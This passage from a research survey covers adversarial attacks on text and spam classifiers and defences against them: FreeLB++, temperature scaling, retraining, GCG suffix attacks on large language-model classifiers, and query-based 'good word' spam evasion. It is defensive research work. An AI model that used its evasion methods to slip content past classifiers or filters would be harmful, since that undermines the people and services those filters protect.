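Li and colleagues made FreeLB++ by removing FreeLB's limit ε on the size of the shifts and taking more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. They noticed that the usual limit, for example 0.01, kept the shifts too small to be useful. On AG News, raising it to 1 increased accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5 to 45.8 per cent for FreeLB and from 21.8 to 45.2 per cent for PGD. Removing the limit gave the same results, since t steps of length α can't move a vector further than about tα. FreeLB and PGD ended up with similar accuracy, so most of the gain must have come from the larger shifts and not from FreeLB's way of updating the weights.

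Clean accuracy rose with the number of steps up to five, and accuracy under attack rose up to 30, before each declined. Li and colleagues think this decline happened because very large shifts produce examples too unlike real text. With the larger shifts, FreeLB's accuracy against BERT-Attack fell slightly, from 43.6 to 42.5 per cent.

A shifted vector seldom matches the vector of any real word, so the classifier may learn to resist changes that no attacker can make and remain vulnerable to some real attacks. In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Llama-3 8B with FreeLB, using three steps and a limit on the shift, then attacked it with changed words and letters. Accuracy under attack rose from 24.5 to 67.3 per cent on FEVER, where the model checks factual claims, and from 40.6 to 65.0 per cent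 on SIQA, a set of questions about social situations. On CSQA, a set of common-sense questions, accuracy under attack fell from 48.0 to 22.1 per cent, although clean accuracy rose by 6 points. It also fell on a fourth set, HotpotQA, but those figures are less reliable because the undefended model had scored 7 points higher there under attack than on unaltered questions.

ASCC and DNE keep the shifts closer to real words. They train the classifier on every weighted average of the vectors of a word and its synonyms. In the invented example from the section on proofs, these averages fill the triangle whose corners are "delights", "joys" and "pleasures". The triangle is smaller than the rectangle that interval bounds use, because it leaves out combinations such as the a value of "pleasures" with the b value of "joys". But the defender has to prepare the synonym sets. Under TextFooler, DNE scored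 44.9 per cent when it trained with the attacker's synonym set and 28.7 per cent when it used a different one.

### Training the classifier to be less certain

Other methods change what the classifier learns to output and leave the texts and vectors as they are. Label smoothing sets a target such as 90 per cent for the correct label instead of 100. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. If one of two labels scores 4 points higher than the other, the classifier's confidence in it is 98 per cent with T = 1 and 60 per cent with T = 10. Training at T = 10 therefore keeps adjusting the network on texts that it already labels correctly.

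*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) compared such methods with adversarial training on six datasets, attacking every text in each test set instead of a sample. The table gives the results for RoBERTa on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, with training time as a multiple of ordinary training time. TAVAT is another method that shifts word vectors, Flooding-X keeps the training loss from falling too low, and TTSO is temperature scaling.

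| Method | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 7.8% | 31.5% | 1.0 |
| PGD | 94.3% | 8.8% | 34.2% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 95.1% | 6.4% | 36.9% | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 95.2% | 9.2% | 37.4% | 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 95.0% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 1.2 |
| Label smoothing | 94.3% | 11.6% | 44.8% | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 94.5% | 23.5% | 52.5% | 1.2 |
| TTSO | 94.7% | 45.6% | 56.8% | 1.1 |
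| TTSO++ | 94.8% | 48.9% | 59.9% | 1.1 |

Temperature scaling gave by far the best result and added almost no training time. The gains were much smaller on multiple-choice questions. On SIQA, TTSO++ raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler attacks from 58.0 to 63.0 per cent, and TAVAT reached 62.3 per cent.

Wang and Lin's TTSO++ sets the temperature to T = 10 + 0.5H, where H is the entropy of the classifier's output, so the temperature rises slightly when the classifier is uncertain. With two labels, H is at most 0.69, so T stays between 10 and 10.35. Given how small this change is, it is surprising that TTSO++ beat TTSO in all 24 combinations of classification dataset, network and attack, by up to 4 points.

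It is less clear that temperature scaling makes the classifier itself more robust. To be 98 per cent confident at T = 10, a network needs a lead of 40 instead of 4 in its raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities. If it then runs without the temperature, that lead gives a confidence that a computer may round to exactly 100 per cent. Deleting a word might not change that figure, so a greedy attack couldn't rank the words by their effect. Wang and Lin recognise that extreme confidence can create an "illusion of robustness", but argue that training at a high temperature corrects it. However, they ran both attacks with default settings, which don't adjust for unusual confidence scores. An attacker who could read the raw scores might do much better.

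FreeLB's weak result doesn't show how FreeLB++ would do on the same sentences. With five steps of 0.03 and a small starting shift, FreeLB could hardly have moved a vector by more than 0.2, so its limit of 1 never took effect, and it differed from FreeLB++ mainly in using fewer steps. Thirty steps might help, but they would probably take more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

### Retraining in Bangla

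Ahmed and colleagues retrained five sentiment classifiers for Bangla comments, using either paraphrases, translations into English and back, or a mixture of every kind of attack in their study. The table gives the attack success rate after retraining, averaged over the five classifiers and four datasets.

| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
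| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

The mixture did best against every attack, but never by more than 4.5 points. BAE's average success rate of 54.2 per cent, mentioned in the first section, comes from classifiers that had already been retrained. Ahmed and colleagues had not yet attacked the original classifiers in the same way, so we can't tell from the table how much retraining helped. They also used a single random seed, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

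The choice of network made a larger difference. BAE succeeded on 40.2 per cent of texts against MuRIL, which was trained on many Indian languages, and on 64.2 per cent against BanglishBERT, which was trained mainly on Bangla. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that MuRIL's larger vocabulary of word fragments makes it less dependent on single words.

### Does a larger classifier need less protection?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights, built from two families of language models. The tasks included detecting spam and judging whether IMDB reviews were positive or negative. The main attack, GCG, uses the network's gradient to choose ten tokens (words or fragments of words) and adds them to the end of the text. These strings are usually gibberish, so the results may not carry over to attacks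 that replace words with synonyms.

Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On IMDB, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model, but less than 20 per cent of the time against one with about 12 billion weights. On spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million.

Howe and colleagues then retrained the models in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. This avoids one weakness of augmentation, which uses only examples made by attacking the original classifier. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had dropped from above 90 to below 20 per cent, and further rounds took it below 5. Accuracy on clean text usually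 stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total, because each round required more.

The protection carried over to BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds text at the end. When the attacker inserted the string shortly before the end, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept much less. No model was reliably protected when the string was at the beginning.

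Attackers had the advantage at every model size tested. If the defender doubled the computation spent on retraining, the attacker could keep a success rate of 2 per cent with less than twice its previous computation. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

### Choosing between retraining and an added layer

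| Defence | Needs the weights | Preparation | Work per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Yes | Attack the training texts, then retrain | One classifier run |
| FreeLB, five steps | Yes | 2.2 to 3.1 times ordinary training | One classifier run |
| TTSO | Yes | 1.0 to 1.1 times ordinary training | One classifier run |
| RTD-Guard (detector) | No | Choose a threshold | Two classifier runs and one of ELECTRA |
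| ATINTER (rewriter) | No | Attack the training texts, then train a rewriter | One classifier run and one rewrite |
| LRSM (vote) | No | Build a word list | Nine classifier runs |

A company that rents its classifier usually can't retrain it and has to add a layer such as LRSM instead. For a company that owns its classifier, which defence takes less computation depends on how many texts come in. Attacking 100,000 news items to produce texts for retraining takes about 36 million classifier runs. LRSM adds eight runs to every incoming text, so it matches that total after about 4.5 million texts. A busy forum would reach that number quickly, but a small company might never reach it. This comparison leaves out the retraining itself, but with a method that needs little computation, such as TTSO, retraining takes less than LRSM almost from the start.

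Separate defence layers are easier to update than a retrained classifier. If a new kind of misspelling appears, the owner can change the spelling corrector in an afternoon and switch it off if it causes trouble. A retrained classifier needs new examples, another training run and fresh tests on ordinary text. If the owner later trains it on new topics, the protection may fade unless that training includes altered texts. Some layers, unlike a spelling corrector, also need updating whenever the classifier changes. RDE, which looks for unusual internal features, needs new measurements each time.

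### Using both

An owner can combine retraining with a defensive layer if the layer and the classifier suit each other. For example, if the classifier will vote on copies of a text with words missing, the owner can train it on such copies. DNE combines synonym training with a vote over several altered versions of the text. A detector can also supply examples for retraining, as in Yoo and colleagues' test of RDE.

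The owner should choose the layer first, retrain the classifier on the layer's output, and then reset the detector's threshold. Temperature scaling, for instance, can change the classifier's confidence on every text, so RTD-Guard's usual threshold may no longer be suitable. The combined benefit can't be calculated by multiplying the separate results, because published detection rates come from attacks on ordinary classifiers, and attacks that beat a retrained one may look different. If 40 per cent of attacks succeed against the retrained classifier and a detector has a published detection rate of 90 per cent for successful attacks, the share that gets past both may not be 4 per cent.

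Abouzaid and colleagues combined three defended versions of Llama-3 8B. One refuses to answer when its output is too uncertain, another is trained to state whether it is sure, and the third removes the dominant pattern from its internal features. A small network selects which version to use for each question. On SIQA, the combination refused 0.3 per cent of unaltered questions and 96.8 per cent of attacked ones. It answered 94 per cent of the remaining attacked questions correctly, but only about 3 per cent remained, so it worked as a detector and restored very few answers. It was less selective on FEVER, where it also refused 14 per cent of unaltered claims. Abouzaid and colleagues leave attacks designed against the whole combination to future work.

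## Traditional classifiers built on word counts

Most of the defences described so far are designed for neural networks. Older classifiers add up a weight for each word, and spammers were already working around them by 2004. These classifiers are simple enough that a defender can sometimes calculate exactly what an attacker could achieve.

### From word counts to a score

Naive Bayes, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) all produce one weight per word and a threshold, but they find the weights in different ways.

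Naive Bayes compares how often a word occurs in each class. If "free" occurs in 10 per cent of spam messages and 1 per cent of legitimate ones, its weight is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.3. A word that is more common in legitimate mail gets a negative weight. The score of a message is

log(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + Σ log(P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)).

Naive Bayes treats words as independent given the label, so "click" and "here" both count in full even if they nearly always occur together. Logistic regression adjusts all the weights at once to make the correct training labels as probable as possible, so it can divide the weight between such a pair. A support vector machine (SVM) is trained to put each training text on the correct side of the boundary by a margin. Its penalty for a text is max(0, 1 − y × score), where y is 1 for one label and −1 for the other, and it also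 penalises large weights.

Many of these classifiers replace plain counts with TF-IDF values, which multiply a word's count by log(N/d), where N is the number of training texts and d is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 reviews, each occurrence of a word found in 100 reviews counts 4.6, while each occurrence of one found in half the reviews counts 0.7. The program then usually divides each text's values by their Euclidean length, √(Σxᵢ²), so that long texts don't get higher scores just for being long.

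The vocabulary is fixed after training, so a misspelled word that isn't in it has no weight and doesn't affect the score. In the word-count classifier from the first section, "delights" had a weight of 1.5 and the film review scored 1.9. Typing "deligths" lowers the score to 0.4, as if the attacker had deleted the word. BERT would at least receive fragments of the misspelled word. A common misspelling can get its own weight when the owner retrains the classifier, and "vi@gra" is then probably a better sign of spam than the correct spelling.

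### Calculating the worst case exactly

If the score is a sum of word weights, replacing a word lowers the score by the old word's weight minus the new word's. If the attacker can also replace each word independently, the defender can find the worst case for m edits by taking the largest possible drop for each word and adding up the m largest of these.

A text might have a score of 1.2, where a score above zero gives the correct label. Its three most damaging replacements would lower the score by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3.

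| Edits | Total damage | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.3 | −0.1 |

Three edits can change the label, but no fewer can. The calculation that certifies this limit also finds the strongest possible attack, so certified accuracy equals accuracy under that attack. Interval bounds on a neural network usually leave a gap between the two. The calculation is also fast. For a 215-word review with eight synonyms per word, the defender looks up at most 1,720 replacement weights, however many combinations the synonyms allow.

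Choosing the largest reductions in score first works only if every edit uses the same number of characters. Suppose the attacker can change ten characters and has three options: one lowers the score by 0.9 and uses six characters, and the other two lower it by 0.65 each and use five. The first lowers the score most, both in total and per character, but leaves only four characters, too few for another edit. The other two together lower the score by 1.3, enough to flip the label. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, point out that this is the knapsack problem, for which no fast exact method is known in general. They round the weights to a fixed grid and solve the problem step by step, which gets as close to the exact answer as the defender wants.

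TF-IDF normalisation causes a different difficulty, because each edit changes the vector length used to divide every value. Suppose a text has two known words with TF-IDF values of 3 and 4 and weights of 1 and 0.5. The weighted sum is 5 and the length is also 5, so with a constant of −0.8 the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If an attacker adds a word with a TF-IDF value of 5 and a weight of zero, the sum is still 5, but the length rises to 7.07. The score falls to −0.09, which changes the label even though the added word has no weight.

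If the constant is zero, dividing by the length can't change the sign of the score, so the simple calculation still gives the right answer. Otherwise, the damage from one edit depends on the other edits. The defender can combine the worst possible sum with the worst possible length, but possibly no single text has both, so the result is again a cautious limit, not an exact one.

### Spam filtering as a game

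Dalvi and colleagues treat spam filtering as a game between the filter's owner and the spammer. The owner loses more from blocking a legitimate message than from letting spam through. The spammer gains from each message that gets past the filter but loses something with every change made to it, and gives up if the losses would exceed the gain.

Their defence starts from an ordinary naive Bayes filter and works out the spammer's best response to it. It then changes one quantity, the probability of seeing message x′ if it is spam:

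P_new(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would turn into x′.

A message becomes suspicious if it looks just innocent enough to pass and a few easy edits to an obvious spam message could have produced it.

They tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add or replace up to 20 words or, when the limit was on length, add up to 200 characters. The figures below are for a filter owner who considers a blocked legitimate message ten times as bad as a missed spam.

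| Spammer's method | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by defended filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not given |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Under the synonym attack, the defence raised the share of spam caught from 15 to 66 per cent. The share was 80 per cent before any attack. The defended filter blocked at most one legitimate message, compared with two for the ordinary filter.

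These gains depend on a spammer who behaves exactly as predicted and doesn't know about the defence. The formula implies that the defended filter would miss spam from someone who made no changes. If the ordinary filter would catch a message and the spammer could easily have disguised it, the formula assigns zero probability to its being spam sent in that form, because a rational spammer would have disguised it. In the word-adding test, the spammer could disguise all 387 messages that the ordinary filter had caught, so by the formula the defended filter would have let all of them through unaltered.

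Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over several rounds, with the spammer fitting a new naive Bayes model to the defended filter's decisions each time. The defence beat ordinary naive Bayes in every round, but neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Innocent words that spammers overused lost their value, so spammers dropped them, and the words became useful again.

### Adding innocent words

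In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how many innocent words a spammer needs to add to get a message past a filter. They trained naive Bayes and logistic regression filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and set both to block 10 per cent of legitimate mail. At that setting, logistic regression missed 31 per cent fewer spam messages than naive Bayes.

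A spammer with no access to the filter can add words that are common in public texts but rare in public spam. Random dictionary words didn't work, because so many spammers had already added them that they made a message look more like spam.

A spammer who can send test messages does better, even though the filter returns only a label. Lowd and Meek's method starts with a legitimate message, then removes its words and adds words from a spam message until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by one word and lie on either side of the boundary. The spammer then adds one dictionary word at a time to the blocked version. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. This avoids the usual weakness of decision-based attacks, because one word can change the label of a message so close to the boundary. A longer search also ranks the good words by strength.

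The table shows how many words must be added to get half of the blocked spam through, and how many test messages it takes to find those words.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: tests | Logistic regression: words | Logistic regression: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best good words found | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

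Logistic regression, the more accurate filter, was easier to beat than naive Bayes once the spammer could test it. Its strongest indicator of legitimate mail had a weight equal to 63 per cent of the score change needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13 per cent for naive Bayes. A stronger penalty on large weights forced the spammer to add 60 to 100 per cent more words, but logistic regression was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. *Adversarial Learning*, a companion paper by Lowd and Meek, studies how an attacker can learn enough about a linear filter from its decisions to evade it.

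One study of spam filters found only frequent retraining to be an effective defence. Adding up to 100 good words (words typical of legitimate mail) to each spam message cut the amount of spam blocked by 63 to 87 per cent for naive Bayes and by more than 99 per cent for logistic regression. The researchers then retrained both filters on 5,000 newer messages, including altered spam, and gave these extra weight. After retraining, the amount of spam each filter blocked was within 1.4 per cent of its level before the attack, whether or not the spammer added the words.

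This is close to a complete recovery, but the test reused the kinds of word list that the filters had been retrained on. A spammer could look for new words that the retrained filter scores as innocent. Lowd and Meek say they assume, and hope, that filter owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

### Training for missing words

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) presents FDROP, a method that trains an SVM against the worst-case deletion of K words. For each training text, FDROP computes the exact worst-case penalty by treating the K words that most support the correct label as missing. It chooses the weights that minimise the total of these penalties.

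In the film review from the first section, the weights of 1.5 and 0.8 and the constant of −0.4 give a score of 1.9. An ordinary SVM applies no penalty, because the score is above 1. With K = 1, FDROP removes "delights", which lowers the score to 0.4 and results in a penalty of 0.6. If both words had weights of 1.15, the full score would still be 1.9, but the lowest score after one deletion would be 0.75 and the penalty only 0.25. The training therefore favours more even weights.

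Globerson and Roweis trained on just 50 emails at a time and tested on 300. On one public collection with 57 word features, FDROP made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM both before and after they deleted words. On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, FDROP did better until about 20 features were missing, after which both methods were no better than always choosing the more common label. They plot these results as curves and don't give exact gains. They also chose K using emails with the same number of deletions as the test, so the defender knew roughly how strong the attack would be. The optimisation was practical for about a thousand texts and a thousand features, far fewer than the 290,000 features in Lowd and Meek's filters.

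### Spreading the weight

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, try more directly to spread weight evenly across words. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, describe one version of this approach, which trains several linear classifiers on different random subsets of the words and averages their weights. Some subsets lack a strong word such as "delights", so the classifiers trained on them rely more on weaker words. Averaging produces a single list of weights, so classifying a text takes no longer than with one linear classifier.

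Biggio and colleagues tested this with 20,000 training emails, 20,000 test emails and 20,000 words. They measured evenness on a scale from 0, where one word has all the weight, to 1, where all the weights are equal. Averaging 20 logistic regression classifiers, each trained on half of the words, raised evenness from 0.309 to 0.341. Bagging, which draws random samples of the training emails instead of the words, raised it to as much as 0.346. On unaltered mail, the share of spam caught, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10 per cent, rose slightly with both methods, from 99.4 to between 99.6 and 99.7 per cent.

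The attack was the exact worst case for features that record only whether a word is present. It went through the words in order of weight, removing those that suggest spam and adding those that suggest legitimate mail. Bagging always made the classifiers more robust to it. Averaging classifiers built on subsets of the words helped logistic regression slightly when there were at least ten of them, but never helped the SVM, even when its weights became more even. The gains were modest. Changing fewer than 20 words cut the average share of spam caught to 80 per cent, both for a single logistic regression classifier and for the averaged ones.

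Spreading weight evenly across words can't guarantee robustness on its own, because the number of edits a text survives depends on its score as well as on the largest weights. If training halves both, the text survives no more edits than before. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) reports that the right penalty on the weights can make a linear classifier much more secure, but that the choice of penalty depends on how the attacker operates. Even weights help against an attacker who can change only a few words. The makers of SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter that adds up the results of several hundred tests, didn't trust learned weights and adjusted them by hand.

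### Which defensive layers carry over

Spelling repair works unchanged in front of a word-count classifier, and probably matters more there because a misspelled word would otherwise lose all its weight. Synonym encoding also works with these classifiers, as in the earlier example of "great" and "mediocre", but still requires retraining. Rewriters such as ATINTER are neural networks, but any classifier can use their output.

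Voting carries over too, but its effect depends on how the program combines the copies' scores. Suppose ten words each add 0.3 to the score and the attacker has inserted one word worth −4, for a total of −1. If each copy keeps 30 per cent of the words at random, about 70 per cent of the copies lack the inserted word, and nearly all of those get a positive score. A majority vote therefore restores the correct label. Adding up the scores doesn't, because their average is 30 per cent of −1, which is still negative. If the attacker had instead inserted ten words worth −0.4 each, the majority vote would also fail. Majority voting protects a linear classifier from a few heavily weighted words, much as spreading the weight does.

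With random synonyms, a linear classifier doesn't need copies. If the program replaces 80 per cent of the words, the average contribution of each word is 0.2 times its own weight plus 0.8 times the average weight of its synonym set. The owner can calculate these values once and store them. Exchanging two words that share a synonym set does a fifth of the original damage. The replacements that lowered the score by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 in the earlier example would together lower it by 0.26 instead of 1.3. An attacker could still look for replacements whose own synonym sets have a lower average weight.

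Other defences work only on neural models. RDE, dynamic attention and FreeLB depend on internal features, attention or word vectors, which a word-count classifier doesn't have. Interval bounds are unnecessary where the exact worst case can be computed.

There is little evidence that a defensive layer helps both kinds of classifier equally. The tests of Sample Shielding and RS&V used neural networks, and the spam-filter papers above used only linear classifiers. Comparing their gains would mean little because the attacks, texts and starting accuracies all differ. A fair test would be to attack both classifiers on the same texts, adjust the number of allowed edits until both fell to, say, 20 per cent accuracy, and then add the same layer to each.

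### Attacks that fool both kinds of classifier

An attacker may craft adversarial examples against a neural network and then use them on a word-count classifier, or the reverse. Direct measurements of how well this works are hard to find, and results for more closely related classifiers are only a rough guide.

Two linear filters trained on the same emails don't share all their weaknesses. In Lowd and Meek's tests, adding words from either of two lists got half of the blocked messages past both naive Bayes and logistic regression, but the number of words needed varied. With words chosen by comparing Reuters news with spam, it took 112 for naive Bayes and 735 for logistic regression. With words from internet discussion groups, it took 257 for naive Bayes and 149 for logistic regression.

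In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) found that attacks on the word vectors of neural networks were very effective only when the target used vectors of the same size as the network the attack was made for. They propose combining networks with different vector sizes as a defence. A word-count classifier differs from a neural network by much more than vector size, which suggests that carefully tuned synonym attacks would often fail to carry over. But the result comes from one kind of attack, and Jin and colleagues found in earlier tests that some examples do fool other networks.

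Misspellings are more likely than added words to work on both word-count and neural classifiers. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "the acting is amateurish", which a neural classifier labelled negative. When an attack changed the last word to "amateirish", the label became positive. A word-count classifier would also miss the misspelled word, which was the only clear evidence in the sentence. The attacker only needs to know which word matters, not the classifier's weights. Adding a list of innocent words to a spam message might influence a neural network less than a word-count classifier, because the network can take their context into account, though this is a guess.

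*TCAB* would be a good starting point for measuring how well attacks on transformers transfer to word-count classifiers. It contains about 1.5 million successful attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and a researcher could run a word-count classifier on the same texts. However, the original labels would not be a reliable standard. Human annotators found that only 51 per cent of the altered sentiment texts they checked had kept their original label, compared with 81 per cent of the abusive comments. One attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic", so a word-count classifier that labelled the altered text "positive" would be right.

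## How the conditions of the test change the result

Several research groups have run TextFooler against undefended BERT on AG News, with different results. BERT's accuracy under attack was 12.5 per cent for Jin and colleagues, who built the attack, 17.3 per cent in the test of ATINTER, 19.1 per cent in the 2021 comparison by Li and colleagues and 45.5 per cent in the test of TextShield. The tests differed in details of their set-up, which abstracts seldom mention. The spread of 33 points is about as large as the gain from FreeLB++, the best defence in the 2021 comparison.

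### The 2021 benchmark

Li and colleagues wanted every defence to face the same attacker, because earlier papers had each chosen their own attacks, synonym lists and query limits. Their attacker had to keep to four rules:

- The altered text must score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original on the Universal Sentence Encoder.
- Each word has at most 50 possible replacements.
- The attacker may change at most 30 per cent of the words in a news item and 10 per cent in a film review.
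- It may make at most 50 queries per word of text.

To set the second and third limits, they ran five attacks on BERT, loosening the settings until accuracy had nearly stopped falling. They left out attacks that try combinations of replacements, which were slow and did poorly within the query limit.

Defences that need synonyms also had to take them from a different table of word vectors than the attacker's. Defences that classify several copies of a text had to average the classifier's scores over the copies (100 for a news item, 16 for a film review) instead of counting each copy's predicted label as a vote.

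The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy on unaltered texts and under each attack. The attacks ran on 1,000 random texts from each dataset. MixADA, from Si and colleagues, adds blends of training texts to ordinary augmentation. InfoBERT is another method that shifts word vectors.

| Defence | AG News: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
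|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TAVAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
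| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

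FreeLB++ came first in five of the six attack columns. In the sixth, BERT-Attack on AG News, six other defences did better.

An attacker can try all three attacks and use whichever works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends counting a text as safe only if it survives every attack in the test. Accuracy measured this way can be much lower than under any single attack. If one attack succeeds on texts 1 to 500 out of 1,000 and another on texts 401 to 900, accuracy is 50 per cent under each, but only 100 texts survive both. Li and colleagues don't give results for individual texts, so the best available substitute is each defence's lowest score under any one attack, which is an upper limit on the stricter figure. On AG News this lowest score is 41.8 per cent for FreeLB++, 38.6 for data augmentation and 37.9 for RanMASK. FreeLB++ leads RanMASK by 13.6 points under TextFooler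 but by only 3.9 on this measure, which is within the margin of error for two separate samples of 1,000. On IMDB, the lowest scores are 39.9 per cent for FreeLB++ and 38.5 for SAFER.

### Two rules that decide the ranking

Li and colleagues also ran tests with looser rules for defenders. The table shows accuracy on AG News under TextFooler attacks. A dash marks a test they did not run.

| Defence | Standard rules | With the attacker's synonym set | Counting votes |
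|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% | 78.6% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% | – |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% | – |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 37.9% | – | 47.9% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 21.5% | – | 68.6% |

Knowing the attacker's synonyms added 11 to 16 points. Under the standard rules, the attacker's table contained about 70 per cent of the words in the defender's table and 73 per cent of the defender's synonyms for those words. The benchmark doesn't report how many of the attacker's synonyms the defender had covered, which would be more useful. SAFER's results show how much this coverage matters. With BERT, SAFER certified 87.35 per cent of IMDB reviews against any attacker who keeps to its synonym table. In the benchmark, TextFooler used another table and cut SAFER's accuracy on IMDB to 39.5 per cent. The two results are consistent, but only the second describes an attacker who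 isn't limited to SAFER's table.

Counting votes had a larger effect for a different reason, which is that it hides small drops in confidence from the attacker. Suppose that all 100 copies of a text favour "sports", with an average confidence of 95 per cent, and that one replacement lowers the average to 85 without changing any votes. An attacker who sees the average knows that the replacement helped, but one who sees only the votes still sees 100 out of 100. TextFooler changes a word only if a replacement lowers the score, so it skips a word that it would otherwise have changed. In effect, the attacker can no longer use a score-based attack and would need a decision-based one.

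The effect of withholding scores is clearest in RanMASK with 5 per cent of the words masked. This hides about two words of a news item, so the copies are nearly identical and their votes nearly unanimous. With averaged scores the defence reaches 21.5 per cent, hardly better than the 19.1 per cent with no defence. With votes it reaches 68.6 per cent, so nearly all of the gain must come from withholding the scores. Masking 90 per cent of the words makes the copies differ, which splits the votes and gives the attacker information to guide the search. At that level of masking, switching from averaged scores to votes added only 10 points.

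A real service may well hide its scores, which makes an attack harder, but SAFER's 78.6 per cent was measured against an attack designed to use scores. Li and colleagues knew of no effective attack on voting defences at the time and called the comparison potentially unfair. If they had counted votes throughout, SAFER would have beaten FreeLB++ by 27 points instead of losing by 20.

Most papers from 2025 and 2026 used their own test conditions. Wang and Lin attacked every text in each test set, which reduces sampling error, but ran the attacks with default settings. Bouri and colleagues reported accuracy as a share of the texts that the network had labelled correctly, which raises every figure. The 2025 paper on LRSM and the 2026 tests of RTD-Guard used fixed adversarial sets, so limits on queries to the defended system don't apply. *GenFighter*, from 2024, came closer to the benchmark, with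 the same four measures and 1,000 texts. Because of these differences in testing, a reader can't compare a new score with those in the 2021 table, even when the attack and the dataset have the same names.

### Why a defence needs an attack of its own

The benchmark runs the same attacks on every defence. This makes the comparison fair, but the test is easier than one that uses adaptive attacks, which target one particular defence. Most of what researchers know about adaptive attacks comes from work on images.

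An attacker with access to an image classifier's weights can compute a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error fastest. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing any adversarial examples. For instance, if a program rounds every pixel before classification, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a standard attack can't make progress. But because rounding hardly alters the picture, the attacker can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, then check the result with rounding in place.

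In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this method and two others to attack nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The defences' designers had claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on spoiled gradients. The attacks cut accuracy to between 0 and 9 per cent for six of these and to 55 per cent for the seventh. The other two defences train on adversarial examples, and the stronger one kept 47 per cent accuracy.

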